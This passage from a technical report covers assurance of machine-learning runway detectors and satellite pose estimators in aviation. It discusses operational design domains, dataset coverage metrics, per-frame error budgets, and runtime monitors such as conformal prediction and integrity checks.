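Every exclusion from the ODD has to be reported to the engineers responsible for the whole system, because it changes what the aircraft can do. Cappi and colleagues excluded cases where the aircraft is inside the approach cones of more than one runway, because a detector alone cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew was cleared to use. They also limited the ODD to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which they used to render images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.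 This second limit leaves out the weather in which a crew would most need a backup. They have since added a flight simulator that can render such conditions.

The core of the ODD is the landing cone, which *LARD* (2023) defines as a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation, based on aeronautical standards. The table below converts these ranges into image properties for the camera used in earlier examples and a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long.

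| Condition | Permitted range | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 to 5,556 m) | Near end of the runway is about 8 pixels wide at the far limit |
| Vertical path angle (glide angle) | 2.2° to 3.8° | At the far limit, the runway is 13 pixels tall on the shallowest approach and 23 on the steepest |
| Lateral path angle | 4° either side | Aircraft is up to 390 m off the centreline at the far limit, so the runway looks skewed |
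| Yaw | 10° either side | Runway moves up to 156 pixels left or right |
| Pitch | Level to 8° nose-down | Runway moves up the image by as much as 125 pixels |
| Roll | 10° either side | Runway tilts by up to 10° |
| Weather and light | Clear daylight | Contrast and brightness stay high |

Working out what the camera would see also exposes mistakes in the stated ranges. The aiming point is a marking 300 m beyond the runway threshold. Read literally, the cone allows the aircraft to come within 148 m of that marking. The aircraft would then be 152 m past the threshold, with the runway's near corners behind the camera, but the ODD requires the whole runway to be visible. LARD 2.0 (Bougacha et al.) avoids this contradiction by measuring distance from the threshold and ending the range 280 m before it.

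The operating conditions must also define "clear" numerically. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which haze cuts contrast to 5%, and contrast falls exponentially with distance. If the visibility is 10 km, which most pilots would call good, the runway keeps about 0.05^(5,556/10,000) ≈ 19% of its contrast at the far limit of 5,556 m and 74% at 1,000 m. A contrast requirement therefore has to account for both visibility and distance.

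Some conditions are not numerical. Cappi and colleagues sort visible features by how they should affect detection. A runway must have its four-sided outline and main markings. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the detector must also work without them. Vegetation and season should make no difference, and cars or a central barrier suggest that the object is a motorway. Developers can use these lists to decide what to vary in the data, for example by including runways with and without tyre marks.

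Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose writing the ODD as a table. Each row lists a condition, whether it is included or excluded, its range, its distribution in service, and the sensor that supplies it. The last two columns are easy to leave out, but they matter because a yaw range of 10° either side doesn't show how often the aircraft flies at 9°, and an empty sensor cell shows that nothing on board can confirm the condition.

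### How much of LARD lies inside its own domain

Dario and colleagues checked the first LARD training set against the cone and found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 images (64%) were inside. Yet Cappi and colleagues had used the same dataset to illustrate compliance with an ODD, and had reported that its positions span the whole cone. Both findings can be true, because images can fill the cone and also fall outside it, and a plot of positions does not show orientation.

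Dario and colleagues do not report which limits the other 4,344 images broke. Occasional violations of each limit could explain the total. If each of the six quantities were within range in 93% of images, independently of the others, all six would be within range in about 64%. Rotations may have contributed. Bougacha and colleagues explain that pitch, roll and yaw affect each other when a generator applies them in sequence, so an image can break a yaw limit even when the generator drew a permitted yaw. For LARD 2.0 they added an "Extended ODD" category for runways where some quantity is outside its range but within twice the limit.

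Images outside the ODD do less harm in training than in testing. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on runways outside it as well. Of the 8,178 runways outside the ODD in the test set, the first detector found 4,632 and the second found 7,808, although the second scored lower inside the ODD. In a test set, images outside the ODD distort the error rate that the safety argument relies on. About a fifth of the images in Dario and colleagues' test set were outside the cone. Their detector was wrong on about 22% of those and 20% of the rest, so the distortion was small. The similar rates also suggest that this detector does not start to fail at the edge of the cone.

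### The same step for a satellite

For satellite pose estimation, the ODD has to cover at least range, sun angle, background and sensor condition. Range sets the target's size in the image. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a satellite one metre across spans 60 pixels at 50 m and 600 pixels at 5 m. Sun angle should be split into two entries. The angle between the Sun and the camera's line of sight determines lens flare, and the angle between the Sun and the camera, as seen from the target, determines how much of the visible side is lit. The background may be black space, the Earth or both, and the sensor entry might set a maximum share of dead pixels.

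The spacecraft has an advantage over the aircraft because its operators can use its orbit and planned orientation to predict the positions of the Sun and the Earth, then choose an approach time that keeps both within the ODD. They cannot do this for a target's unknown tumbling, because the network has to estimate the target's orientation.

### Measuring whether the data cover the ODD

EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative. Complete data include all relevant conditions and combinations of conditions. In representative data, each condition appears at about the frequency the ODD specifies for service. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for ways to show that data meet both requirements. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* offers a grid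 for choosing methods to check completeness and representativeness and to handle corner cases. The findings fed into Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that guidance still does not specify which metrics are adequate.

Stefani and colleagues work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and their method for representativeness starts by choosing a target distribution for each parameter. They prefer real-world data, then a trusted simulation, then a physical assumption, then expert judgement. If none of these is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They then compare the dataset with the target using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

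D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

Here P is the target share of each bin and Q is its share in the dataset. Zero means a perfect match. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a failure. They stress that these are rules of thumb, not regulatory limits.

LARD 2.0, for example, is designed to take ten images from each of three distance segments, so each has a third of the data. An aircraft flying at constant speed would spend 26%, 35% and 39% of its time in them, from farthest to nearest. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.013, which is excellent. EASA also suggests the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. With 200 images in these proportions, the dataset passes at the usual 5% level (5.6 against a limit of 6.0), but with LARD 2.0's 110,000 it fails with a score of about 3,050.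 The mismatch is the same in both cases, but the test becomes more sensitive as the dataset grows. Collecting more data therefore makes a dataset more likely to fail, which is why the DLR researchers rejected the test for large datasets.

A dataset can get a good divergence score for representativeness while missing a condition completely. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in haze and the dataset has no hazy images. If everything else matches, the divergence is about 0.08, which counts as "good".

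Completeness is meant to catch that gap, but counting conditions one at a time is not enough. If a developer divides each of the cone's six quantities into ten bins, a few thousand images will fill all 60 bins, and a chart of each quantity will look complete. But the bins form a million combinations, and the 7,868 LARD images inside the cone can fill at most 0.8% of them. With five bins per quantity there are 15,625 combinations, and 7,868 images placed at random would fill about 40% of them. Adding four levels of light and five of visibility would multiply either number of combinations by 20.

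One compromise, which EASA anticipates, is to cover every pair of conditions. Six quantities with ten bins each have only 1,500 pairs of bins. But a dataset could cover all of them and still have no example of a distant, wet runway under a low sun, because that combines three conditions.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (DLR, 2026) presents a method for covering the full set of parameter combinations. Developers group similar parameters, identify which ones depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide the rest into bins sized according to how critical each parameter is. Each remaining combination needs at least one test scenario, and the method lists any that lack one. In a collision-avoidance case, this cut the number of combinations by about 60%. For example, an aircraft far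 above cannot become a threat a few seconds before the closest point of approach, so that combination needs no test.

Runway ODDs allow similar reductions. LARD 2.0 permits 30° of roll beyond 4,500 m but only 10° within 2,500 m, and it also narrows the yaw range. These limits remove about 46% of the combinations of distance, roll and yaw. However, adding one parameter with ten bins multiplies the total by ten, so reductions of this size cannot offset the growth from a long list of conditions.

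Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that having a scenario in every bin does not guarantee correct behaviour there. Their method also leaves out purely categorical parameters, such as which airport the aircraft is approaching. This is a serious gap for a runway detector because the 7,868 images inside the LARD cone show only 27 runways, and hundreds of views of one runway provide little evidence about how the detector will perform on another.

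Completeness and representativeness also conflict somewhat, because adding rare combinations to complete a dataset makes them more common there than in service. The DLR process checks representativeness first and repeats the loop after adding data. It would probably be simpler to keep two test sets, a representative one for estimating error rates and one with extra rare combinations for finding weaknesses.

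### Severity classes and their targets

How many errors are tolerable depends on what they could cause. For large aeroplanes, the guidance on airworthiness rule 25.1309 sorts failure conditions by severity and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour:

| Severity | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D |
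| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

For the runway detector, a missed runway that leads to an early go-around might be minor, while an undetected position error close to the ground could be catastrophic. A low probability is not enough for a catastrophic outcome, because the rule also forbids any single failure from causing one.

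The safety targets are per flight hour, so a budget per landing needs converting. With one landing per two-hour flight, 1 dangerous error in 100,000 landings is 1 in 200,000 flight hours. That meets the target for major failures but is 50 times too frequent for hazardous ones. If the detector is a backup that the aircraft needs on only 1 landing in 1,000, the rate falls to 1 in 200 million flight hours, which meets the target for hazardous failures but is still five times too frequent for catastrophic ones. This assumes that the detector is no more likely to fail when the aircraft needs it, which may not be true at an unfamiliar airport.

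### From landings to frames

Suppose the budget for a wrong position with no timely alarm is 1 in 100,000 landings in which the detector is used, and the detector processes 300 frames per approach. If frames fail independently with probability *p*, and any single error is dangerous, then:

P(at least one wrong frame) = 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ ≈ 300*p*

The limit on *p* is therefore 0.00001 / 300, or about 3 in 100 million frames. No runway detector described so far comes close to this. A developer would need about 90 million independent frames without an error to support the claim that a detector meets the limit.

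Both assumptions are unrealistic, and changing them moves the limit by several orders of magnitude. Low sun or an odd runway marking can cause errors that last for many frames. If each episode produces 30 wrong frames, the budget still allows only one episode in 100,000 landings, but the permitted share of wrong frames rises to 1 in a million.

A tracking filter changes the limit much more. Suppose it removes all errors except runs of three or more wrong frames. If errors are independent, the chance of such a run is about 298*p*³, so *p* can be as high as 0.32%. If instead 1 error in 100 comes from a lasting cause and always produces such a run, the chance of a dangerous error is at least 300 × *p* × 0.01, and the limit falls to about 3 in a million. A detector built to the 0.32% limit would then exceed the landing budget about a thousandfold.

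| Assumption | Permitted share of wrong frames |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, each one dangerous | 3 in 100 million |
| Errors last 30 frames, each episode dangerous | 1 in 1 million |
| Errors last the whole approach | 1 in 100,000 |
| Independent errors, filter stops all but three in a row | 3 in 1,000 |
| Same filter, but 1 error in 100 persists | 3 in 1 million |

With a filter, then, how often errors begin and how long they last matter more than the average error rate. Developers need image sequences to measure both. The images in LARD 2.0 come from separate, randomly chosen positions, so developers cannot use it to test whether a detector that fails on one frame would recover on the next.

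### How EASA and Daedalean treated frame errors

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied this problem in two early projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first ended in 2020 and used a visual landing system. The project proposed measuring how well a trained network generalises and where it fails, then using the results to assess the safety of the complete system. Because that system includes monitors and filters, the network did not have to meet the aircraft-level target alone.

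The second project, described in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to a camera system that looks for other aircraft. A detection in one frame creates only a tentative track, which the system does not report until the tracker confirms it. If the network then misses the aircraft for a few frames, the tracker extrapolates its path. The tracker therefore reduces both false alarms and missed aircraft, and it uses no machine learning so that the safety analysis is easier. However, if confirmation requires three detections at one per second, a real aircraft appears on the display at least two seconds after the network first detects it.

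The design also shows why an error rate needs a unit. The camera's images measure 4,290 × 2,800 pixels, and the software cuts them into 512 × 512 tiles for the network. Without overlap, that makes 54 tiles per image, or 194,400 an hour at one image per second. If any false detection were dangerous, a target of one dangerous error per 100,000 flight hours would allow about 5 false detections per 100 billion tiles.

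Two systems with the same ODD can need very different error budgets. Cima and colleagues consider using the same system either to advise a pilot or to supply tracks to a fully autonomous aircraft. The altitude, weather and camera limits are identical in both uses, but a pilot can check a false track against a thumbnail image, whereas an autonomous aircraft might swerve in response to it.

### Where this step goes wrong

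An ODD limit gives no protection in flight if nobody can check it, and some limits may depend on conditions that the aircraft cannot sense. Foggy images pass Dario and colleagues' ODD check because LARD does not record weather or lighting. Similarly, a weather report describes conditions at the airport and may miss a patch of fog on the approach. The developer can build a monitor for a measurable substitute, such as image contrast. Otherwise, the crew has to check the condition before switching the detector on, or the developer has to extend the ODD to include the condition and test the detector in it.

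Conditions that nobody listed are harder to deal with. In Werner and colleagues' format, the developer assumes that any attribute missing from the table has no effect, and has to validate that assumption. In LARD's real photographs, for example, the runway tends to sit towards the bottom right of the image. Cappi and colleagues attribute this to where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits, but camera position is not one of the cone's six quantities. The best way to find such omissions is probably to compare the ODD with data from another source, such as the real footage here, because people reviewing their own list tend to overlook the same things again.

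The error metric may also be a poor measure of the hazard. In the LARD architecture, the first network draws a box around the runway, and a second stage looks for the runway's corners inside it. A box that cuts off the nearest tenth of the runway can overlap the correct box by 90% and count as right, even though two corners are missing. The second stage can still find every corner in a box twice the necessary size, but that box counts as wrong because the overlap is only 50%. If the budget limits dangerous position errors, the developer should count frames in which the computed position is outside its tolerance, and use overlap only to diagnose the first network.

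Scores designed for comparing detectors can hide a hazard. Bougacha and colleagues created a metric that does not penalise a detector for finding runways just outside the ODD. The detector trained on extended runways scores slightly higher on this metric, at 0.698 against 0.688, but lower on the ordinary score inside the ODD, at 0.627 against 0.697. The lenient metric is reasonable for benchmarking, since those runways are real. But at an airport with parallel runways, the detector may go unpenalised for finding the runway next to the one the aircraft is supposed to land on.

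## Choosing and building the runtime monitors

The error budget limits how often a wrong position may go without a timely alarm, so the developer next has to decide what will raise that alarm. The names of the methods are a poor guide, because researchers often call a monitor an out-of-distribution detector when it actually looks for signs that the network is wrong. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat they address, which largely determines what data they use:

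| Monitor | Threat | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | The vehicle has left its stated operating conditions | Position, attitude and other sensor readings, sometimes the image |
| OOD monitor | The conditions are permitted, but the input is unlike the training data | The input only |
| OMS monitor | The network is wrong, even on a familiar input | The network's internal values or its outputs |

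An unusual value inside the network may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary image incorrectly. Dario and colleagues therefore classify any monitor that uses internal values as an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, and judge it only by whether it detects the network's wrong outputs.

The monitors run in series, with the ODD and OOD monitors first because they don't need the network's output. Rejecting a frame early saves computation, but the processor still has to be fast enough for frames that pass every check.

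### Rules on position and attitude

An ODD monitor for the landing cone takes the aircraft's position from a satellite receiver and its attitude from inertial sensors, converts them to the cone's six quantities, and rejects the frame if any quantity is out of range. It needs no training, because the limits come from the ODD, and it is the easiest monitor to verify. It makes about a dozen comparisons per frame.

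The same height error changes the measured glide angle more as the aircraft nears the runway. At the near end of the LARD 2.0 range, 580 m before the aiming point, the permitted glide angles correspond to heights between 22 and 39 m. A height error of 5 m there changes the measured angle by about 0.5°, and the permitted band is 1.6° wide. Tightening both limits by 0.5° would leave a band of 0.6°, so the developer needs a better height sensor or a wider tested range.

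Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, apply similar rules to a drone that looks for people on a landing site. The drone must be 20 to 50 m above the ground, flying at no more than 10 m/s, with its camera within 10° of vertical. The satellite receiver gives altitude above a reference surface, so the monitor subtracts the mapped terrain elevation to get height above the ground. An altitude of 235 m over terrain at 198 m gives a height of 37 m, which is permitted.

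The drone must also stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the airfield. This keeps streets and houses that were missing from the training data out of the images, without any image analysis. A list of tested airports could do the same for a runway detector. But such rules miss any condition that the sensors don't measure, such as fog.

### Limits on image properties

To compare images with the training data, an OOD monitor can reduce each one to a few numbers. Torens and colleagues chose four after interviewing experts on perception, and Dario and colleagues use the same ones, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

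- Brightness is the average pixel value after conversion to grey. Very low or high values suggest bad exposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, which falls in haze.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey levels are spread. If *p* is the share of pixels at each of the 256 levels, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, divided by its maximum of 8. Low contrast gives low entropy.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, according to a standard edge filter.

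The developer computes these numbers for every training image and fits a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to each property. The developer then sets the limits at chosen quantiles, for example so that 1% of the distribution lies beyond each one. In flight, the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. The calculation takes a few operations per pixel.

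Each property the monitor checks adds false alarms. If the accepted range for each of the four properties excludes 1% of values at each end, and the properties are independent, the monitor rejects 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% of images from the same distribution as the training data. Dario and colleagues' monitor rejected about 19% of their ordinary test images, all of which show runways that were not in the training set.

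Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. Suppose entropy and edge amount have a correlation of 0.8, because sharp, detailed images score high on both. An image with entropy 1.5 standard deviations above average and edge amount 1.5 below passes both limits. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues use to assess several properties together, accounts for the correlation:

D² = (1.5² + 1.5² + 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 22.5

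If the properties are roughly normally distributed, only 1% of training images have a D² above 9.2, so this image is very unusual. If both properties were 1.5 above average, D² would be only 2.5.

Each property responds to only some faults. When Torens and colleagues put tape over the lens to blur the picture, only the edge amount changed clearly. A more serious weakness for landing is that a distant runway fills only a tiny part of the image. Glare over a patch of 50 × 50 pixels can hide the runway completely, but it changes the average brightness of a 1,024 × 1,024 image by at most 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Computing the properties again on a crop around the runway would help, as long as the crop is correctly placed.

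An image with normal brightness and contrast can also show an unfamiliar runway layout. To detect changed content, developers can train an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor rejects images with a large reconstruction error. Ferreira and colleagues think autoencoders are more likely than simple image statistics to notice changed content, but warn that an autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it protects. It could accurately rebuild an image that the runway detector cannot handle.

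### Boxes and distances inside the network

The OMS monitor in Dario and colleagues' experiment is a box abstraction. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Run the detector on the training images and record the values in its last layer before the output, for each runway it detects.
2. Keep only the values from correct detections.
3. Group similar sets of values into clusters.
4. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value in each dimension. These limits form a box.
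5. In operation, accept a detection only if its values fall inside one of the boxes.

Clustering helps the monitor reject values that fall between groups of correct detections. Suppose the layer has two values, and correct detections give either about (0.2, 0.9) or about (0.9, 0.2). A single box around both groups would run from about 0.2 to 0.9 in each dimension and accept (0.5, 0.5), which resembles neither group. A small box around each group would reject it.

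The check needs only two comparisons per dimension for each box, and developers can add it without retraining the detector. But it accepts wrong detections whose internal values look normal, and it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway. Dario and colleagues' detector found only 78% of the runways in the ordinary test set. On an approach, the aircraft's systems indicate that a runway should be in view, so several frames without a detection should trigger a separate alarm.

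A distance monitor measures how far the network's internal values for a new image are from those for the training images, for example by finding the few nearest training images. For 6,410 training images with 384 numbers each, this takes about 10 MB of storage and 2.5 million multiplications per frame, which is small compared with what the network needs. Some monitors save memory by recording only which neurons were active. Others check whether different layers support the same answer.

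It's hard to know in advance which layer to use. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best layer and method vary by dataset, and that there are no agreed guidelines for choosing them. They also mention an earlier comparison in which several monitors performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers. A developer should therefore expect to test several monitors on the actual detector.

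### Confidence scores and ensembles

A network's own confidence score takes the least computation to obtain, because the network produces it along with its answer. For classifiers, the score usually comes from a softmax, which turns raw outputs into numbers that add up to one. Raw outputs of 10 and 5 give 99.3% for the first class, and so do raw outputs of 5 and 0, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. An energy score instead uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is about 10 for the first pair and 5 for the second, so it preserves the difference in strength between the two pairs.

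Detectors such as those in the YOLO family compute a confidence score by multiplying the probability that a box contains an object by the probability of its class. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues note in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) that this score often over- or underestimates the true uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues find confidence scores promising for detecting unfamiliar inputs but less good at detecting actual errors. Most of the methods are for classifiers.

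An ensemble uses disagreement between several networks as a sign of possible error. If four networks place a corner near pixel 512 and a fifth places it at 530, the system can reject the frame or discard the outlier. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with different neurons randomly switched off. Both methods multiply the computation. Hardware that processes 30 frames a second with one network would process only 6 if it had to run five in turn.

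Ensembles miss errors that their members share. Zouzou and colleagues trained two versions of YOLO on the same runway images and found no clear correlation between how well the two detectors' boxes fitted each image. This is encouraging for ensembles of different architectures, but it is weak evidence of whether both detectors would fail in low sun. Both were nearly always roughly right, so the comparison mostly concerns small differences in fit.

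### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a margin that has a stated chance of being wide enough. It does not change the network. It needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled images that the developers did not use in training. Suppose they measure the error in one corner on 19 such images and sort the results, in pixels:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, **2.6**, 4.1

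For *n* calibration images and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. With 19 images and α = 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 2.6 pixels. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than 2.6 pixels. The errors need not follow any particular distribution.

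Zouzou and colleagues apply this so that the box around a runway usually contains the whole runway. Before they added margins, very few boxes did, although both detectors scored above 96% on the ordinary measure. A box can miss part of the runway on any of its four sides, so they assign a quarter of α to each side. With a target of 70%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74–77% of cases, and the added margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. Dividing α equally is cautious, which probably explains why coverage exceeded the target.

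A fixed margin in pixels suits runways that appear large in the image better than those that appear small. In one version, the margin averaged 11.8 pixels on the left and 8.9 on the right, which would expand an 8-pixel-wide box to about 3.6 times its original width. A margin proportional to the size of the box avoids this problem, but it was larger on average in these tests.

A 70% target is far below what aviation requires, and stricter targets need much more data. With four sides, α = 10% takes at least 39 calibration images, and α = 1 in 100,000 takes at least 399,999.

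Conformal prediction with a fixed margin also can't serve as a monitor, because the margin is the same in fog as in clear air. To vary the margin by image, developers can divide each calibration error by the network's uncertainty estimate for that image and calculate a multiplier from these ratios. If the multiplier is 2.2, an image with an uncertainty of 0.8 pixels gets a margin of about 1.8 pixels, and one with an uncertainty of 3 pixels gets 6.6. The system can then reject any frame whose margin exceeds, say, 5 pixels.

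### Where the conformal guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If fog doubles every error in the example, the 2.6-pixel margin covers only images whose error would have been 1.3 pixels or less in clear air. Only 12 of the 19 images met that limit, so coverage falls from 90% to roughly 63%, and the method does not detect the drop. Coverage can also fall undetected if developers calibrate on simulated images and then fly with a real camera. Cima and colleagues describe checking that inputs fit the expected distribution as a prerequisite for performance guarantees, so an OOD monitor should run before the conformal step.

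The guarantee applies to average coverage, so it can also hold when coverage in haze is poor. Errors in successive frames tend to be similar, so the margin could cover 90% of all frames by covering every frame on nine approaches and none on the tenth. For a safety argument, it would be better to calibrate on whole approaches, using the largest error on each as its score. Each approach then counts only once, so a calibration set of the same size requires many more approaches.

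If earlier monitors reject some images, developers should calibrate the margin only on images that pass those monitors, because the margin will apply only to those. The coverage figure does not include missed runways, because they have no box to enlarge.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

Consistency checks rely on real scenes changing in predictable ways. A runway should not flicker in and out of view, and it should look larger as the aircraft approaches. These checks need little computation, but engineers have to write the rules for each application or learn them from image sequences.

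For the runway detector, checks that compare estimates between frames work better at short range. At 1,000 m and 70 m/s, a 45 m runway grows from 39.9 to 42.9 pixels wide in one second, and a one-pixel error shifts the estimated distance by only 24 m, so a 100 m jump between frames is clearly wrong. At 6,000 m, the runway grows by less than a tenth of a pixel in one second, and a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by about 800 m, so the check has to tolerate jumps of hundreds of metres or average over many frames. At any range, it misses constant or slowly growing errors.

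Other sensors can catch steady errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's output with a second camera or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They consider such checks very effective for tasks with a geometric answer, which include both examples in this report. However, sunlight that blinds one camera may also blind a second camera of the same type.

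### Integrity monitoring borrowed from satellite navigation

A monitor can also check the corners of a runway against each other, because the runway's real shape is known. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites are enough for a solution. A fifth lets it detect that the measurements disagree. A runway image gives eight measurements, two for each corner, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for checking.

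The check depends on how large an error is normal, so the network must output its uncertainty. It does this through a separate output that gives a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. To estimate the coordinates themselves, the network produces a heat map for each corner, turns the map into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the positions. If 70% of the weight is on column 10 and 30% on column 11, the corner is at column 10.3, which is more precise than the map's grid.

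Nobody can label an image with the correct σ. Training instead minimises a loss that, for one coordinate with error *e*, is essentially *e*²/2σ² + ln σ. With an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if σ is 1, about 1.2 if σ is 2, and about 1.5 if σ is 4. The network therefore does best when σ matches the typical size of its errors. The check then has five steps:

1. Find the pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
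2. Project the known runway corners back into the image from that pose.
3. Take the differences between the projected and predicted corners, and keep only the part that no small change of pose could explain.
4. Divide each remaining difference by its σ, square the results and add them up.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum is above a threshold.

If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each spare measurement. The chance that a fault-free image exceeds a threshold *T* is then e^(−*T*/2). A false alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of 9.2, and 1 in 1,000 gives 13.8. Suppose the squares of the unexplained differences, measured in pixels, add up to 9. If every σ is 1 pixel, the sum is 9 and the image just passes at the 1% level. If every σ is 0.5 pixels, the sum is 36 and the image fails.

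On LARD images cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, three standard networks had mean errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output stage. All ran at 30 to 60 frames a second on a laptop. The predicted σ was typically about one pixel and slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing it by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would give about 4%.

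To test the check, they imitated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When they applied this shift to all the validation images, the sums separated clearly from those of the unaltered predictions. This is good evidence that the check catches one large error of that kind, but they did not test it on a range of real failures. They also split the images at random, while Dario and colleagues split theirs by runway because images of the same runway are too similar. Accuracy and calibration may therefore be worse at a new airport.

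The check's main weakness is that six of the eight independent ways in which the coordinates can be wrong look like a change of pose, leaving it almost nothing to detect. If all four corners move 3 pixels to the right, the best-fitting pose turns by about 0.2°. If the network makes the whole runway look slightly too large, the fitted pose is too close to the runway. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. It would also pass if the network chose a parallel runway of the same size.

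More spare measurements would help. Using eight runway points instead of four would give ten. With four points, taking the attitude from inertial sensors would leave three unknowns and five spare measurements, provided the attitude is accurate to a small fraction of a degree.

Anyone reimplementing the method should check the paper's pseudocode and loss function. The pseudocode reverses the accept and reject decisions described in the text, and the printed loss counts the logarithm twice, which would make σ about 29% too small.

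### Checking what the network has recognised

A network can predict consistent runway corners with high confidence from an image crop that contains no runway. Valentin and colleagues, who studied a landing network's internal representation in 2026, propose checking whether the features the network normally relies on are present. In their view, EASA's guidance covers monitoring inputs and outputs but is missing this third kind of monitoring.

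The network is a vision transformer, which divides a 224 × 224 crop into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The final stage, which turns these descriptions into runway corners, has only about 1,500 parameters. That is too few for much processing, so the information about the runway must already be in the patch descriptions.

The individual numbers in a patch description have no clear meaning, so the researchers use dictionary learning to find 512 patterns, called atoms, and approximate each description by adding together at most eight of them. These approximations capture more than 90% of the variation in the descriptions. One atom may respond to runway edges and another to the texture of a particular simulator.

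The next step separates content, such as runway markings, from style, such as colour or rendering. The images come from one flight simulator and three satellite-image services. An atom active on 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.9% and 2.1% of the patches from these four sources probably responds to something they share. One active on 6%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1% probably responds to the first source's style. The researchers divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean, which gives about 0.05 for the first atom and 1.6 for the second. They label the half of the atoms with the lowest ratios as content.

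By their measure, 82% of the final stage's reliance is on content atoms. This high share is reassuring but does not show that the network is accurate. A version trained from scratch had almost the same share, 80%, but a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

The monitor takes as input an average of the patch descriptions, weighted by the same weights that determine the corners. It finds the atoms active in that average and computes a score that starts low and that each active atom can only raise. For example, if the score starts at −3 and each active atom adds 1.5, the estimated probability that the runway features are present is 5% with no active atoms, 50% with two and 95% with four. The fitted monitor uses 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those are content atoms. Finding the active atoms takes roughly 1.6 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the transformer.

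In the test, half the crops contained the runway and half came from the same pictures but had all four runway corners outside the crop. The monitor scored the crop with the runway higher in 96% of random pairs, which makes it a useful check on the earlier stage that chooses the crop. The study did not test the much harder task of finding images where the predicted corners of a visible runway are 5 pixels off. The researchers also learned the atoms from the test images themselves, so the result is not fully independent.

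They point out that if all four sources share a feature such as clear skies, an atom responding to it would count as content. A parallel runway would presumably activate the same atoms as the correct one. An engineer can see which atoms were missing and what kind of image patch each normally responds to, which a distance or confidence score doesn't show. Retraining may change the atoms, though, so the developers would have to repeat the analysis for each new version.

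### Training a monitor on degraded images

If developers know which conditions harm the network, they can produce those conditions artificially and train a second network to recognise them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out a seven-step process and try it on a network that reads speed-limit signs:

1. Identify the harmful factors and how to simulate them. They chose haze and blur.
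2. Apply every combination at several strengths. Five levels of each gave 25 versions of 4,110 images, or 102,750 in all.
3. Measure the original network's accuracy on each version.
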